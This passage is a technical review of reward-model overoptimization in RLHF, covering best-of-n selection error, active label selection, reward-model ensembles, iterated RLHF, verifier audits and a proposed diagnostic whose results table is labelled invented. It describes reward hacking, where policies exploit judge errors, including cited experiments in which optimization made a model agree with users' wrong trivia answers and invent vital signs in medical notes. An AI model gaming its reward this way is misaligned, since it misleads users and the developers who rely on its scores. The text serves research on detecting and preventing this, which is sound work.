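The response with the highest proxy score usually scores that high partly because of error. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then, on average, half of any given proxy score is error. The table shows the expected scores of the best-of-n winner.

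| n | KL | Proxy score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for the overestimate, √(V(1 − λ)) × mₙ. V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, and mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 16, mₙ is 1.77, so with V = 1 and λ = 0.5 the overestimate is 1.25, as in the table.

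A widening gap between proxy and gold scores therefore doesn't prove that optimization has gone too far, because in the table the gap grows while true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues point out that with independent normal errors the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose, so the decline they observed must have another cause, such as errors with heavier tails or a reward model that fails on unfamiliar responses. A developer could estimate V and λ from randomly chosen responses, calculate the gap that independent normal errors would produce, and treat a much larger gap as a warning.

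Testing on held-out data does not remove this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example with randomly assigned treatments, noiseless outcomes and separate data for fitting and evaluation. The fitted model is accurate on average but has the wrong shape. Choosing the treatment with the highest predicted outcome leads to the region where the model is most wrong, so the recommended treatment has a high predicted outcome but a true outcome of zero.

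### How uneven labelling could move the peak

Active selection may reduce a reward model's errors where it collects labels and leave them large elsewhere. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on 90 per cent of responses and 2 on the other 10 per cent, which the acquisition rule undersampled. True quality has the same distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Proxy score | Share from the neglected group | Average true quality |
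|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 45% | 1.59 |
| 4 | 87% | 1.11 |

The highest scores come mostly from the neglected group, because large errors produce more extreme scores. True quality therefore falls as the proxy score rises from 3 to 4, even though the errors within each group are normally distributed. Average accuracy on random responses might barely show the problem, since 90 per cent of responses have small errors.

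This example illustrates a possible effect of active selection. No published study seems to have compared full proxy and gold curves for reward models trained on actively selected data and on randomly selected data. Zhao and Jun report that their selection rules improved both accuracy and best-of-n results, but the best-of-eight experiment described earlier tests only one optimization strength.

The effect of active selection probably depends on the selection rule. Rules that compare strong responses with each other, such as double Thompson sampling, collect labels near the top of the score range, which is where optimization pushes responses. Rules that pair the best response with the worst may teach the reward model little about which of several strong responses is best.

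*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether optimization exploits errors that the labels don't reveal. In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and an AI judge rewarded it for agreeing with the user. Optimizing the model against this judge raised the rate at which it gave the wrong answer from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent.

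The researchers then corrected the judge wherever they had obtained a true label. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the starting model, the error rate was still above 33 per cent, because 97 per cent of the labelled answers were correct. Envelope sampling starts from the answers an optimized model would give and adds weight to the rarer ones. With 256 labels chosen this way, the error rate fell to 2.1 per cent.

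A second experiment used medical notes and a judge that rewarded completeness. A language model revised the judge's criteria using eight labelled notes. When those eight notes came from the starting model, optimization raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent. When they came from envelope sampling, the share after optimization was 1.0 per cent. Another language model, rather than doctors, served as the reference.

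These experiments support the idea that optimization moves towards unlabelled errors, but neither sampling method used the judge's uncertainty, whereas many acquisition rules do. They also suggest that active selection could reduce overoptimization if it targets the kinds of outputs an optimized policy will produce.

### When ensemble disagreement has chosen the labels

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can be used to help prevent overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method overoptimized in best-of-n sampling, even with n = 12,500 and a quarter of the training labels reversed. In reinforcement learning, both methods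 also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization.

An ensemble cannot protect against errors that all its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors, but did not eliminate it. Ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the ensemble's average score is biased, adding members leads to the best policy for that score.

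Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how misleading agreement can be. If J reward models have a shared error with variance C and independent errors with variance U, then

- variance of the average score's error = C + U/J
- expected disagreement = U(J − 1)/J

Reward models in an ensemble can agree more closely and yet be less accurate if they share an error. Suppose each of five models has an independent error with variance U, and all five share an error with variance C. If C is 0 and U is 1, the error variance of their average is 0.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If C is 0.5 and U is 0.1, the error variance is 0.52 and the disagreement is 0.08. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, since the same scores would result if true quality differed by that amount.

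Choosing which responses to label by ensemble disagreement probably makes low disagreement even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an ensemble is wrong about 100 responses, and its members disagree on 80 of them. The developer collects labels for responses like those 80, and retraining corrects 70 of the errors but makes the members agree on wrong scores for the other 10. The ensemble now has only 30 errors, but its members agree on all of them. This is an inference, and it applies most strongly when the developer uses the same ensemble to choose responses for labeling and to detect overoptimization.

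*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) relies on disagreement even more. It generates 20 responses to each prompt and measures how much the ensemble members disagree about which is best. Prompts with high disagreement go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest for training the policy. The ensemble never trains on its own labels, so it does not directly reinforce its errors. But if all its members confidently prefer a bad response, that mistake can enter the policy's training data unchecked.

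On two small language models, AERO achieved higher win rates than three other online methods for a given number of labels. The same reward model supplied the labels and determined the win rates. Singhal and colleagues separately tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where the results were competitive. A developer could measure the errors that disagreement doesn't reveal by also sending people a random sample of the low-disagreement prompts.

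### Retraining on the policy's responses

In iterated RLHF, the developer collects new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrains the reward model and optimizes the policy again. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd ln k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. The extra rounds would not remove the ordinary selection error described above.

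*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small language models and a larger gold reward model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained. Policies trained on the first round's data fell to negative gold scores when the KL divergence exceeded about 200, while those from later rounds stayed positive.

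Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. Training it on only the latest 1,000 comparisons still clearly improved on the first round, so the benefit did not come only from having more data. Restarting each round from the original policy was safer than continuing from an overoptimized one, which often failed to recover.

Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores as well as their averages. At high KL, the distributions moved apart again in every round. A small average gap can hide large errors among the highest-scoring responses, so a developer should examine those responses separately.

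Retraining the reward model on the policy's responses can make errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that the policy generates the responses used to train the next reward model and so influences what that model learns. In small neural network simulations, this feedback was most likely to drive the policy away from the optimum when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. They added a correction that discourages the policy from exploiting this influence. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the corrected policy won 63 per cent of untied comparisons with the standard policy when the correction used the labeller's true preferences, and 55 per cent when it did not.

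Neither study used an acquisition rule to decide which of the new pairs to label. Old comparisons can be reweighted towards the current policy instead of collecting new labels, as in the off-policy correction discussed earlier, but this cannot reveal errors on responses that the old data did not cover.

### Audits on the policy's own outputs

A reward model can appear to get worse in an audit when only the policy has changed. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows this with verifiers, which are models that check whether an output meets a particular requirement. It measures their performance by AUC, the probability that a verifier scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

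In one experiment, an engine design had to be feasible and also meet a mass requirement. The feasibility verifier can identify infeasible designs, but it has no reason to score a feasible design lower for having the wrong mass. If q is the share of failed designs that are feasible, then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own measures how well the verifier ranks successes above infeasible designs. A_cross measures how well it ranks successes above feasible designs that fail on mass. For a perfect feasibility verifier, A_own is 1 and A_cross is 0.5.

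Training raised the share of feasible designs from 26 to 87 per cent and more than tripled the success rate, but the verifier's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.51. In matched tests after training, the verifier still had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 for its task of detecting infeasible designs. For one of the trained policies, q was 0.97, so the overall AUC was 0.03 × 0.966 + 0.97 × 0.519, or 0.53. A perfect feasibility verifier would have scored slightly lower, at 0.515, so a developer choosing by overall AUC would have preferred the imperfect one.

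A low AUC can also reflect real exploitation of the verifier. In another test, a different optimizer found designs that the verifier rated 99.99 per cent likely to be feasible, but only 1.8 per cent were. The overall AUC alone is not enough to tell such exploitation from a harmless change in the mix of failures.

Retraining in response to such a fall can damage a good verifier. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on heart-signal software that had to run within a device's time and memory limits. One verifier had an AUC of 1.00 on designs from the starting policy. After retraining on the improved policy's designs, labelled by overall success, its AUC on the original designs fell to 0.57. Using labels for the correct requirement instead raised the AUC only to 0.77, because the new data contained too few designs that violated the limits. Adding an equal number of designs from the starting policy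 restored the AUC to 1.00.

The repair is to keep examples of the kind of failure the verifier is meant to detect in both the audit and the retraining data. This applies directly to reward models that score several criteria separately, and a reward model with a single score probably has a similar problem. Once the policy stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining comparisons are harder, so accuracy on them can fall even if the reward model is unchanged. An acquisition rule that selects only from the latest responses could also omit old mistakes that the reward model still needs to recognise.

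### A corrected diagnostic

To measure overoptimization after active selection, a developer can use fresh random labels at several optimization strengths:

1. Freeze the reward model and choose the policy versions or values of n to test in advance.
2. Draw new prompts at random from the target distribution. Generate a response to each from the starting policy and from every optimized version, without filtering by score or disagreement.
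3. Have people compare each optimized response with the starting policy's response. An AI judge can help if it played no part in labelling, selection or training, and if random human labels correct its errors.
4. For each strength, subtract the observed win rate from the average win probability the reward model predicted, and calculate a confidence interval for this gap.
5. Choose the stopping point on one set of prompts and report its results on another.
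6. Separately, test the reward model on a fixed collection of earlier failures.

The table shows invented results for 500 prompts per strength.

| Optimization | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate | Gap, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 64% | 62% | 2 ± 4 points |
| Medium | 78% | 66% | 12 ± 4 points |
| Strong | 90% | 61% | 29 ± 4 points |

The reward model clearly overestimates the improvement at medium optimization strength, although the policy is still much better than at the start. The policy's quality seems to fall by 5 points under strong optimization, but the standard error of that difference is about 3 points if the results are treated as independent. The developer would need more labels to be confident of a decline.

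Before this test, the developer should recalibrate the reward model with random labels, as Gao and colleagues did with their proxies. Otherwise, ordinary overconfidence could look like overoptimization. Random mistakes by an AI judge could also look like overoptimization, because they pull the observed win rate towards 50 per cent. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single quality measure looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble, and that a second measure with independent errors can separate the two. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice for these measures, because their errors are probably not independent.

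Reporting the best result from the same data used to choose it would bring back the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares statistical corrections for this problem in randomized experiments and finds that the best method depends on whether the analyst wants to reduce bias, choose the best option or obtain reliable intervals. Re-evaluating the chosen result on new prompts removes the need to choose a correction.

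To find out whether active selection changes overoptimization, the developer should repeat the overoptimization test with a reward model trained on the same number of randomly selected comparisons. Grouping the results by how well the acquisition rule covered similar responses would show whether any extra error occurs where the rule selected few comparisons for labeling.
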